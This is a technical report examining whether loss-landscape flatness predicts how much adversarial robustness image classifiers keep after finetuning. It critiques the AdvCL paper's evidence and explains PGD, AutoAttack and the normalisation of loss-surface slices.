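# Loss-landscape flatness as a predictor of adversarial robustness after finetuning

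## What does it mean for adversarial robustness to transfer?

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to answer correctly when someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. A network that labels 95% of ordinary test pictures correctly can get all of them wrong after changes too small for a person to notice. Special training partly fixes this weakness but takes a lot of computation, so engineers would like to do it once, while training a general-purpose model (pretraining), and then adapt that model to many smaller tasks with little further computation (finetuning).

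A model may lose some of its robustness during finetuning. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a flat loss surface as a sign that a pretrained model will keep more of it. Flat means roughly that shifting the model's weights barely increases its error under attack. Whether the proposal holds depends a good deal on how one measures robustness and on what the finetuning changes.

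### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

A classifier scores each class and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns an image *x* to class *c*. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any valid image *z* within a distance ε of *x* that receives a label other than *c*. The set of images within that distance is the threat model. A robustness figure means little without a threat model, since any classifier fails if the attacker can change the whole image without limit.

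Work on robustness transfer usually assumes an attacker who can change each colour value in an image by at most 8/255. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value can move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker can change every value at once, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each). Some papers write the same limit as ε = 8.

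Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks tolerate random noise with a very large variance, yet for virtually any image, a tiny step in some direction changes the label. An attack is a method for finding such a direction.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Attacks need something to climb, and the usual choice is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores fit the correct label less well. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The adversarial loss is the highest loss that any permitted change can produce. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, estimates it as follows:

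1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each colour value, and move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has gone past the limit back to it, then return to step 2.

The number in the attack's name is the number of rounds, so PGD-20 runs twenty rounds. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

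PGD can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured with it can overestimate the true value. Croce and Hein traced such failures to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With cross-entropy, if a network's scores are large enough, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD without a direction to step in. They demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient vanished at almost every coordinate. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant restored a usable gradient without changing any of its classifications, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate.

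Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one of which uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10% lower. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on it and describes it as a popular benchmark.

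The choice of attack can change how pretrained models compare. Fan and colleagues compared their pretraining method, AdvCL, with supervised adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-10. After finetuning, the AdvCL model was clearly more accurate under PGD-20, at 50.45% to 44.40%, but the two were nearly equal under AutoAttack, at 42.57% to 42.22%.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum:

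$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and *L* for the loss. The expectation averages over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. ρ(θ) is the adversarial loss as a function of the weights.

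In practice, the trainer alternates between attacking a batch of images with PGD while the weights are fixed and updating the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers ρ if the functions are smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily anyway. Their widest CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with PGD-20. For comparison, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) report 95.01% and 0.00% for an ordinarily trained network in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. They also report that adversarial training often takes at least ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is why people want to do it only once.

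### Four ways to finetune

The pretrained part of the model is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A linear head, a single layer that turns features into class scores, sits on top of the encoder. Pretraining fits the encoder with an adversarial objective, with or without human labels. AdvCL uses no human labels because it builds on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Finetuning then attaches a new head for the new task, because any head from pretraining has the wrong classes.

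Finetuning schemes differ in which weights they change and in what data they use:

| Scheme | Weights that change | Data for the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear finetuning (SLF), or linear probing | Head only | Clean images |
| Adversarial linear finetuning (ALF) | Head only | Adversarial examples |
| Standard full finetuning | All | Clean images |
| Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) | All | Adversarial examples |

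An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows why it matters whether retraining changes the encoder. They divided adversarially trained networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Robustness held, and even rose slightly, when they retrained only the very last blocks, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features.

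The same pattern appeared when they changed tasks, from CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) to CIFAR-10. With SLF, the robust model reached 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% under PGD-20, while a non-robust encoder reached 83.05% and 0.00%. They then finetuned all the weights on clean data, with a penalty for features that drifted from the originals. With the penalty almost at zero, which is close to standard full finetuning, clean accuracy rose to 89.07% and robust accuracy fell to 0.61%. A much stronger penalty brought robust accuracy back to 17.61%, with clean accuracy at 79.35%. Fan and colleagues leave standard full finetuning out of their study because they think it cannot preserve robustness.

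With ALF and AFF, the final robustness comes from both the pretrained model and the finetuning. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) separated the two contributions by finetuning the same robust model twice, once on clean images and once on adversarial ones. For a Swin transformer (a common image architecture) on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, adversarial finetuning accounted for 99% of the final robustness under AFF but only 13% under ALF. Training a head on adversarial examples also does not make up for a non-robust encoder. When they started from non-robust models, ALF stayed below 5% robust accuracy on both datasets they tried.

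So AFF is a poor setting for testing whether a property of a pretrained model helps its robustness survive, because most of the robustness measured there is new. Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results support this. Across five pretraining methods, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 16.07% to 42.57% under SLF but only from 46.19% to 49.77% under AFF, and supervised pretraining fell from second place to last. ALF changed the SLF results far less. For the four methods tested with both, it raised accuracy under PGD by 1.6 to 3.6 points and left their order unchanged. A predictor could do well under SLF and be useless under AFF simply because the models differ so little after AFF.

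SLF is the best way to isolate inherited robustness, but freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee that robustness will transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports strong correlations between models' vulnerability on ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for pretraining, and their vulnerability after linear probing on other datasets. These correlations describe how models compare with each other, and the amount of robustness that survives can still vary with the pair of tasks. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) found that robustness carried over from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, while a model pretrained on ImageNet lost much of its robustness on CIFAR-10.

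How much robustness survives also depends on what it is compared with. Shafahi and colleagues had a robust ImageNet model with about 27% accuracy under PGD-20 at a limit of 5/255. After SLF on CIFAR-10 it scored 22.66%, which is most of its original robust accuracy, but a network that they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start reached 53.11%. Clean accuracy also affects the score, because an image that the model already mislabels cannot count as robust. A better classifier can therefore score higher under attack without being any harder to fool on the images it gets right.

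### Other things called transfer

In this report, robustness transfer means how much of a pretrained model's adversarial robustness remains on the new task after finetuning. Two related research areas use "transfer" differently.

One question is whether robust models make better starting points for ordinary accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, finetuned robust and standard ImageNet models on 12 classification datasets and compared their accuracy on clean images. The robust models were less accurate on ImageNet but matched or beat the standard ones on the new tasks. On CIFAR-10, with only the head trained, the robust model reached 95.50% and the standard model 81.29%. With all weights trained, the gap shrank to 98.70% against 97.72%, and on some datasets it vanished. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial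 Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, found that the advantage under linear finetuning grows as the new task gets further from the old one. Neither result shows how the finetuned models perform under attack, and both papers distinguish their question from the one Shafahi and colleagues studied.

The other literature concerns adversarial examples that transfer between models. An attacker without access to a target model's internals can craft examples on a substitute model (the surrogate) and hope that they also fool the target. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that steers training towards flat regions of weight space. The resulting attacks beat those from surrogates trained with early stopping, the usual method, by up to 28.8 percentage points. A search for "flatness" and "transferability"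 will find both this work and the proposal about pretrained models. But here flatness helps the attacker and the setting involves no finetuning, so the finding is not evidence for or against that proposal.

### Two loss surfaces

The term "loss landscape" is also ambiguous. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) depends on both the weights θ and the image *x*, and one can vary either while holding the other fixed.

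The input surface is the loss as a function of the image, with the weights held fixed. PGD climbs this surface. Mądry and colleagues explored it by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had very similar heights, so they trusted PGD to estimate the adversarial loss. Almost by definition, a robust model's input surface stays low everywhere within the perturbation limit.

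The weight surface shows how the loss changes as the weights vary and the data stays fixed. Each point is a different network, and its height is that network's loss over a whole set of images. For the adversarial version, the height is ρ(θ) from the formula above. Since ρ(θ) includes the inner maximum, the attack has to be rerun whenever the weights change, because the worst change to an image for the original network may not be the worst for its neighbour.

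The flatness proposal concerns this adversarial weight surface. The surface is flat where small changes to the weights, relative to their size, barely raise the adversarial loss, and sharp where the same changes raise it quickly. Definitions differ in the direction and size of the changes. The loss can be high even where the surface is flat. For example, a network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes nearly equal scores for every image has an adversarial loss near ln 10, about 2.3. Small changes to its weights may barely change that loss, but the network is useless as a classifier.

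Flatness in the weights is also not the same as flatness in the inputs. Gubri and colleagues combined SAM with an attack that seeks flat regions of the input surface. The combination worked better than either method alone, which they took as a sign that the two act on separate factors. The proposal is intuitively appealing largely because finetuning moves a model through weight space, but under SLF only the head's weights move.

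## Where does the claim about flatness come from, and what was shown?

The flatness proposal takes up one short paragraph in the paper by Fan and colleagues, who mainly wanted to make robustly pretrained models faster to finetune. Two earlier methods for adversarial contrastive pretraining, RoCL and ACL, got much of their final robustness from adversarial training during finetuning, which is slow. With ResNet-18, the small image network used throughout the paper, 25 passes over the training data took 57 minutes under AFF and a little over two minutes under SLF. Fan and colleagues wanted an encoder robust enough that SLF would be sufficient.

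They thought the difficulty was that contrastive pretraining and finetuning train the network on different tasks. Pretraining teaches the encoder to match altered copies of an image, while finetuning teaches the network to classify images. An encoder can resist attacks on the matching task but still be vulnerable to attacks on the classifier built on it, even when both stages use the same images, as they do in the main experiments. "Transfer" in those experiments therefore means transfer from one task to another within CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

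### How AdvCL pretrains an encoder

AdvCL builds on SimCLR, a common form of contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two altered copies, called views, of every image in a batch by random cropping, flipping and recolouring. The encoder and a small extra network turn each view into a vector *z*. For a view *i* and another view *j* of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/t\right)}{\sum_{k} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/t\right)}$$

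where sim is the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way), *t* is a constant and *k* runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss is small when *z*ᵢ lies closer to the other view of its own image than to views of other images. With more than two views per image, the total loss adds up this expression over every pair from the same image.

AdvCL uses four views of an image *x*:

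- two random copies τ₁(*x*) and τ₂(*x*), as in SimCLR
- an adversarial view *x* + δ, which is the whole image with a change of at most 8/255 per colour value. There are no labels to attack, so the attacker chooses δ to raise the contrastive loss
- a high-frequency view *x*ₕ, which keeps only the fine detail. A Fourier transform splits the image into slow and fast variations in brightness, a filter removes everything within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a picture

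RoCL and ACL attack the random copies instead of the original image. Fan and colleagues objected that a real attacker alters full images, while a random copy may show only a small part of the image. They added the high-frequency view because earlier work had linked fine detail both to good generalisation and to the parts of an image that attackers alter most.

They also worried that an encoder trained only to match views might not separate classes well enough for a robust classifier. To supply something like labels, they ran the unlabelled images through another network, one already trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, and sorted the resulting features into clusters. The number of an image's cluster then serves as its pseudo-label *c*. The full objective combines the contrastive loss with adversarial training on these pseudo-labels:

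$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(\tau_1(x), \tau_2(x), x+\delta, x_h\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)} \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x+\delta')),\, c\big)$$

Here *f* is the encoder with weights θ, φ is a temporary linear head, ℓ_CL is the contrastive loss, ℓ_CE is cross-entropy and λ is 0.2. Since nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, AdvCL averages the second term over five clusterings, with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters.

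Most of the benefit comes from attacking the whole image. On CIFAR-10 with SLF, accuracy under PGD-20 was between 42.12% and 43.51% when the attack changed the random copies, and 50.19% when it changed the original. The high-frequency view raised that to 50.45%. Leaving out the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy to 48.89%. The ImageNet network brings in outside data, but AdvCL still reached 50.10% when the clustering used a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

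### How robust the finetuned models were

Fan and colleagues compared AdvCL with four baselines: RoCL, ACL, ordinary supervised adversarial training, and AP-DPE, which combines several self-supervised pretraining tasks (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Robustness*). The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, SLF | CIFAR-10, AFF | CIFAR-100, SLF | CIFAR-100, AFF |
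|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 42.57 | 49.77 | 19.78 | 24.72 |
| Supervised | 42.22 | 46.19 | 19.53 | 21.61 |
| ACL | 39.13 | 49.27 | 16.33 | 23.63 |
| RoCL | 28.38 | 47.88 | 8.66 | 22.38 |
| AP-DPE | 16.07 | 48.13 | 4.17 | 22.53 |

AdvCL comes first in every column. Under SLF it beats the best earlier self-supervised method, ACL, by about 3.4 points on both datasets. Its lead over supervised pretraining on CIFAR-10 is only 35 of the 10,000 test images, and Fan and colleagues report the best model for each method and setting, not how much results vary across repeated runs. AdvCL needs no labels, but its pretraining took about 105 hours on their hardware, compared with about four for the supervised model.

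Under PGD-20, however, ACL scores slightly higher than AdvCL after AFF, with 52.82% against 52.77% on CIFAR-10 and 29.38% against 28.73% on CIFAR-100.

Fan and colleagues also transferred the encoders to STL-10, a dataset with ten classes and far fewer labelled images. This kind of transfer is closer to what an engineer would want from a pretrained model. From CIFAR-10 to STL-10 with SLF, AdvCL reached 25.74% accuracy under AutoAttack and ACL reached 25.29%. From CIFAR-100, ACL did better, with 21.75% against 20.86% for AdvCL. AdvCL was clearly ahead under PGD-20 in both cases.

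### The picture of the loss surface

After reporting accuracy, Fan and colleagues present visualizations that might explain why AdvCL does well. The first set shows how cleanly the features separate the classes, the second shows what kind of image activates a single neuron, and the last shows the loss surface, under the heading "Flatter loss landscape implies better transferability".

Fan and colleagues plot the adversarial loss for RoCL, ACL and AdvCL models after SLF. Each plot is a slice through weight space, with the model's trained weights at the centre. The loss changes more slowly around AdvCL's weights than around those of the other two. From this they conclude: "This justifies that our proposal has a better robustness transferability than baseline approaches."

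The conclusion depends on the premise that flatness indicates good transfer. To support this premise, they cite a single earlier paper, which they say showed flatness to be "a good indicator for superb transferability".

### What the cited paper found

In the cited paper, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019), Liu, Long and colleagues investigated why networks pretrained on ImageNet do so well on other tasks. They mainly compared training ResNet-50 on a new dataset from ImageNet weights with training it from random weights. All of the work concerned accuracy and loss on clean images.

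One measure of flatness around the final weights was the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalues give the curvature in the directions where the loss bends most sharply. The 20 largest were much smaller for networks that started from ImageNet weights than for networks trained from scratch. Slices of the clean loss were also flatter around the pretrained networks' final weights.

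Liu and colleagues explained this by how far the weights move. Finetuned networks stayed near the ImageNet weights whatever the new dataset was, while networks trained from scratch ended up far away, even on the same data. If the ImageNet weights lie in a wide flat region, a network that moves only a little will still be inside it after finetuning. A very different task moves the weights further, perhaps out of the region.

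The distances the weights moved during finetuning fit this explanation reasonably well. When all weights were finetuned, the distance (scaled by the size of the dataset) was 1.22 for Caltech-101, whose everyday objects are much like those in ImageNet, and the test error was 4.57%. For CUB-200, which has 200 species of birds, the distance was 2.38 and the error 21.04%. But for Stanford Cars the weights moved even further, 3.70, and the error was lower than for CUB-200, at 13.95%. Telling apart 200 species of birds is also hard for reasons unrelated to the loss surface, so comparing datasets can't isolate what flatness contributes.

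They backed the account with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss. If W(P) stands for the pretrained weights and W(Q) for the finetuned ones, it gives

$$\|W(Q)-W(P)\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt{(y_Q - y_{P\to Q})^\top (H_Q^\infty)^{-1} (y_Q - y_{P\to Q})} \;+\; \text{small terms}$$

Here y_Q holds the labels of the new task, y_{P→Q} holds the labels one would predict for the new images from the pretraining task, and H_Q^∞ measures how similar the new images are to each other. The better the two sets of labels agree, the less the weights have to move, and an earlier result shows that a smaller move implies a tighter bound on the test error. Flatness does not appear in the bound. A companion theorem shows that the loss has a gentler slope at the start of finetuning when the tasks are similar, but that slope is with respect to the network's internal activations and does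 not measure curvature around the final weights.

Liu and colleagues found that pretraining leads to flatter minima after finetuning. Fan and colleagues needed a different claim, that the flatter of two pretrained models transfers better. The first finding can't establish this, because networks with and without pretraining differ in almost everything. Pretraining could produce both flatter minima and good accuracy without one causing the other, in which case the two might be unrelated among pretrained networks.

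In a few experiments, Liu and colleagues compared pretrained networks with each other, but they did not use flatness to explain the differences. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on photographs of food, and networks pretrained on scenes did better on pictures of rooms, which they attributed to the similarity of the tasks. They also pretrained a ResNet-50 on food photographs and finetuned copies from different points in that pretraining on the bird photographs in CUB-200. With more pretraining, accuracy on the birds rose and then fell, while accuracy on the food kept improving. They thought the network had begun to fit details, and even noise, specific to the food pictures. They did not report a plot of flatness at those points, which would have directly tested flatness as a predictor.

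The explanation from Liu and colleagues concerns weights that move during finetuning, so it barely applies to SLF, the setting where Fan and colleagues plotted their loss-landscape slices. The cited evidence also does not cover the change from clean to adversarial loss, since Liu and colleagues did not set out to study robustness.

### How much the slices can support

Without the citation, the only evidence for the claim is the three slices. They are consistent with it, since the most robust of the three models has the flattest surface. But if flatness had nothing to do with robustness, the most robust of three models would still be the flattest one time in three. Fan and colleagues report no number for flatness and no correlation, and their text does not rank RoCL against ACL, so the evidence amounts to one comparison.

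Fan and colleagues did not plot the loss surfaces of supervised pretraining or AP-DPE, which would have been informative. Supervised pretraining is almost exactly as robust as AdvCL under AutoAttack after SLF, so if flatness tracks robustness, its surface should be nearly as flat as AdvCL's and flatter than ACL's. AP-DPE should have the sharpest surface of all. Fan and colleagues also had several versions of AdvCL, trained with different views, whose accuracy under PGD-20 ranged from 42.12% to 50.45%. Slices of all these versions would have made a much fairer test than slices of three separate methods, because the versions share an architecture, a dataset and most of a training procedure.

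A more basic problem is that flatness is measured too late here to be a useful predictor. The slices show the adversarial loss of a complete classifier, with its linear head already fitted to the new task. At that point one can attack the classifier and measure its robust accuracy directly, which takes far less compute than drawing a slice, since a slice needs a new attack at every point. To be a forecast, a flatness measurement would have to come from the pretrained model before finetuning, or at least avoid the need for a more compute-intensive kind of finetuning.

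Fan and colleagues had already measured robustness directly and presented the slices as supporting evidence, not as a way to predict it. The stronger claim, that one could choose between pretrained models by looking at their loss surfaces, comes from the paragraph's heading and its description of the earlier paper.

Repeating the measurement would also take some guesswork. Fan and colleagues don't specify whether they moved the weights of the encoder, the head or both. If they moved only the head, the slices don't measure how sensitive the encoder's weights are, and in a ResNet-18 with ten classes the encoder has about 11 million weights and the head about 5,000. They also don't say whether they used training or test images, or which attack they ran at each point. The instructions in their code repository cover pretraining and SLF but not the slices.

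The choice of attack could matter more for some of these models than for others. After SLF on CIFAR-10, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 points for the supervised model, 3.7 for ACL, 7.9 for AdvCL and 11.2 for RoCL. A slice based on a short PGD attack would therefore understate the adversarial loss by different amounts in different panels, and possibly at different points within a panel.

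### Order under SLF and order under AFF

Suppose all these gaps were filled and flatness turned out to rank the five methods perfectly by their AutoAttack accuracy under SLF. It would still be a poor guide to their accuracy under AFF, as the CIFAR-10 figures show:

| Pretraining | Rank under SLF | Rank under AFF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| ACL | 3 | 2 | 1 |
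| RoCL | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AP-DPE | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The squared differences add up to 14, so for five methods it is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 0.3$$

The ranks on CIFAR-100 are exactly the same, so the correlation there is also 0.3.

The supervised model accounts for most of the disagreement. When its pretraining and finetuning use the same labelled images, AFF mostly repeats its earlier training, and it gains only 4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 32 for AP-DPE. Chen and colleagues designed AP-DPE to precede adversarial finetuning, so its weakness under SLF is not very surprising. Without the supervised model, the correlation among the other four rises to 0.8. The three methods shown in the slices keep the same order under both schemes, so someone who looked only at those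 three would conclude that the slices predict AFF results just as well as SLF results.

Five methods are too few to estimate the correlation between the two schemes precisely, and some of the gaps under AFF are tiny. AP-DPE and RoCL are 0.25 points apart on CIFAR-10, and swapping their order would raise the correlation to 0.4. The correlation also varies on STL-10, where the results cover four methods. It is 0.8 for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for those pretrained on CIFAR-100.

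## How is a slice of the adversarial loss surface drawn?

Checking slices like those of Fan and colleagues requires the exact procedure for drawing them. Each slice covers either a line or a plane in weight space.

Many later papers draw their slices with a method from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, who plotted the ordinary loss on clean images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adapted it to the adversarial loss. If *w* stands for the trained weights, *d* for a direction and α for the distance moved, the height of the slice is

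$$g(\alpha) = \rho(w + \alpha d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here ρ is the adversarial loss, *n* is the number of images, and the network *f* carries the moved weights.

### The procedure

For a slice along one direction:

1. Draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution for every weight. Together these numbers form the direction *d*.
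2. Normalise *d*, which means rescaling its parts to match the sizes of the network's own weights.
3. Choose a step α and add α*d* to the trained weights.
4. Attack the moved network afresh with PGD.
5. Average the cross-entropy loss over the attacked images to get *g*(α).
6. Return to the trained weights and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next α. Plot the losses once the steps cover the chosen range.
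7. Repeat everything with new random directions, then average the curves or check that they look alike.

For a slice along two directions:

1. Draw *d* and a second direction *e*, and normalise both.
2. For every pair (α, β) on a grid, set the weights to *w* + α*d* + β*e*.
3. Attack each of these networks afresh and average its loss over the attacked images.
4. Plot the losses as a surface or a contour map.

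The two random directions don't need to be adjusted to make them perpendicular, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. Li and colleagues give the expected cosine similarity of two Gaussian vectors as roughly √(2/(π*n*)), where *n* here is the number of weights. For a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, the expected similarity is about 0.0002.

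On one graphics card, Wu, Xia and Wang needed about two hours to compute a one-direction slice of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and about four days to compute a two-direction slice of the same model. Both kinds of plot showed the surface changing in the same way during training, so the researchers mostly used one direction.

*Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) calls the dependence on randomly chosen directions a significant limitation of the method. The problem seems small for adversarially trained classifiers. Wu, Xia and Wang redrew their slices along ten random directions and got curves of very similar shape. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) averaged over ten directions, with 51 values of α and 128 test images, which comes to 65,280 attacked images per curve. Using more images didn't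 change the curves much.

Besides random directions, the plotting toolbox *GradVis* (2019) can use directions that the user supplies or that it computes from the path the weights took during training. Li and colleagues recommend the computed directions for plotting that path, since a random plane captures almost none of it.

### Why the direction needs normalising

A network can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and turns an input *x* into *a*·relu(*bx*), where relu keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive *x* comes out unchanged when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and also when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, because *b* shrinks it tenfold and *a* restores it.

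Adding 0.05 to *b* changes it to 1.05 in the first version, which raises the output by 5%, and to 0.15 in the second, which raises the output by 50%. A slice that moved *b* by fixed amounts would show a gentle surface for the first network and a steep one for the second, although the unperturbed networks give the same output for every input.

Real networks that use ReLU have the same symmetry. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change any output. Batch normalisation, a common component, adds even more freedom because it rescales each filter's outputs to a standard spread, whatever the size of the filter's weights.

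Li and colleagues showed that this can reverse a comparison. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of either 128 or 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch one wide. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times, so the apparent sharpness did not predict which network generalised better.

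The reversal came from the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates in each pass over the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often. Smaller weights look more sensitive to a step of fixed length. Once Li and colleagues normalised the directions, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper, in line with their higher test error, but the differences were much subtler.

### Filter and layer normalisation

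Li and colleagues' remedy is filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of an ordinary layer. In a linear head, each class has its own filter. If *d*ₗ,ⱼ is the part of the direction that belongs to filter *j* of layer *l*, and *w*ₗ,ⱼ holds the filter's trained weights, the rule is

$$d_{l,j} \leftarrow \frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|$$

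where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this step α is a relative distance. At α = 0.1, every filter has moved by a tenth of its own length, and at α = 1 the added noise is as large as the filter itself.

In the two-weight network, each weight is its own filter, so a step of α = 0.05 that raises both weights turns (1, 1) into (1.05, 1.05) and (10, 0.1) into (10.5, 0.105). The output rises by 10.25% in both cases.

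The per-layer variant scales the direction once for each layer:

$$d_l \leftarrow \frac{d_l}{\|d_l\|}\,\|w_l\|$$

Suppose a layer has two filters of equal shape, with lengths 1 and 7. A random Gaussian direction has a part for each filter, and the two parts have about the same length. Layer normalisation keeps them equal, at about 5 each. At α = 0.1, the small filter moves by about 50% of its length and the large one by about 7%. Filter normalisation would move both by 10%. The difference matters when batch normalisation follows the layer, because the small filter may then be as important as the large one.

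Li and colleagues found filter normalisation more accurate, and show a case where the layer-normalised plot looked flatter for the network with the worse test error. Stutz and colleagues use layer normalisation and report that the choice has little effect on visual judgements of adversarial slices, though filter normalisation makes everything look flatter. They attribute this to its shorter steps, which have an average length of 21.49, compared with 33.13 for layer normalisation. This explanation is incomplete. The squared lengths of a layer's filters add up to the squared length of the layer, so the two formulas give directions of equal length whenever they cover the same weights. The gap must come from something else, perhaps which parameters each version moved. Whatever the cause, one shouldn't compare a filter-normalised slice from one paper with a layer-normalised slice from another.

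Stutz and colleagues also tested their normalisation by multiplying all the convolutional weights of a trained network by 0.5 or by 2. Batch normalisation cancels out this rescaling, and the slices stayed almost identical. The test covers the rescaling of whole layers but not of single filters.

Normalising over the whole model at once, which *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) lists among the available methods, does not solve the problem. In the two-weight example, a direction that raises both weights equally can be scaled to the length of the full weight vector. At α = 0.05, it adds 0.05 to each weight of the (1, 1) network, and the output rises by about 10%. It adds 0.35 to each weight of the (10, 0.1) network, and the output becomes 4.7 times as large.

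According to the same 2024 paper, filter normalisation limits how far the weights move but not how far the layers' outputs move, and for some networks those outputs still explode. In a chain of 18 single ReLU weights, for example, raising every weight by a moderate 50% multiplies the final output by 1.5¹⁸, or nearly 1,500.

### Why every step needs a new attack

Drawing a slice of the adversarial loss requires a new attack at every point. Attacking the trained network once and measuring the loss on the same adversarial images at every point would save nearly all the computation, but it would not produce a slice of the adversarial loss.

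The saved images are still valid attacks on the moved network, but they may no longer be the worst ones. For example, if a classifier's score for the correct class is *x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, an attacker who can change each input by ε lowers both and reduces the score by 1.1ε. If the second weight then moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the old attack reduces the score by only 0.9ε, because lowering *x*₂ now raises the score. A new attack would lower *x*₁ and raise *x*₂, reducing the score by 1.1ε again.

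If the attacks were perfect, the reused images would give the correct loss at the centre of the slice and a loss that was either correct or too low everywhere else, so the curve would look too flat. The size of this error can differ between networks because it depends on how quickly the worst attack changes as the weights move. A network whose worst attacks change quickly could look flatter than it is.

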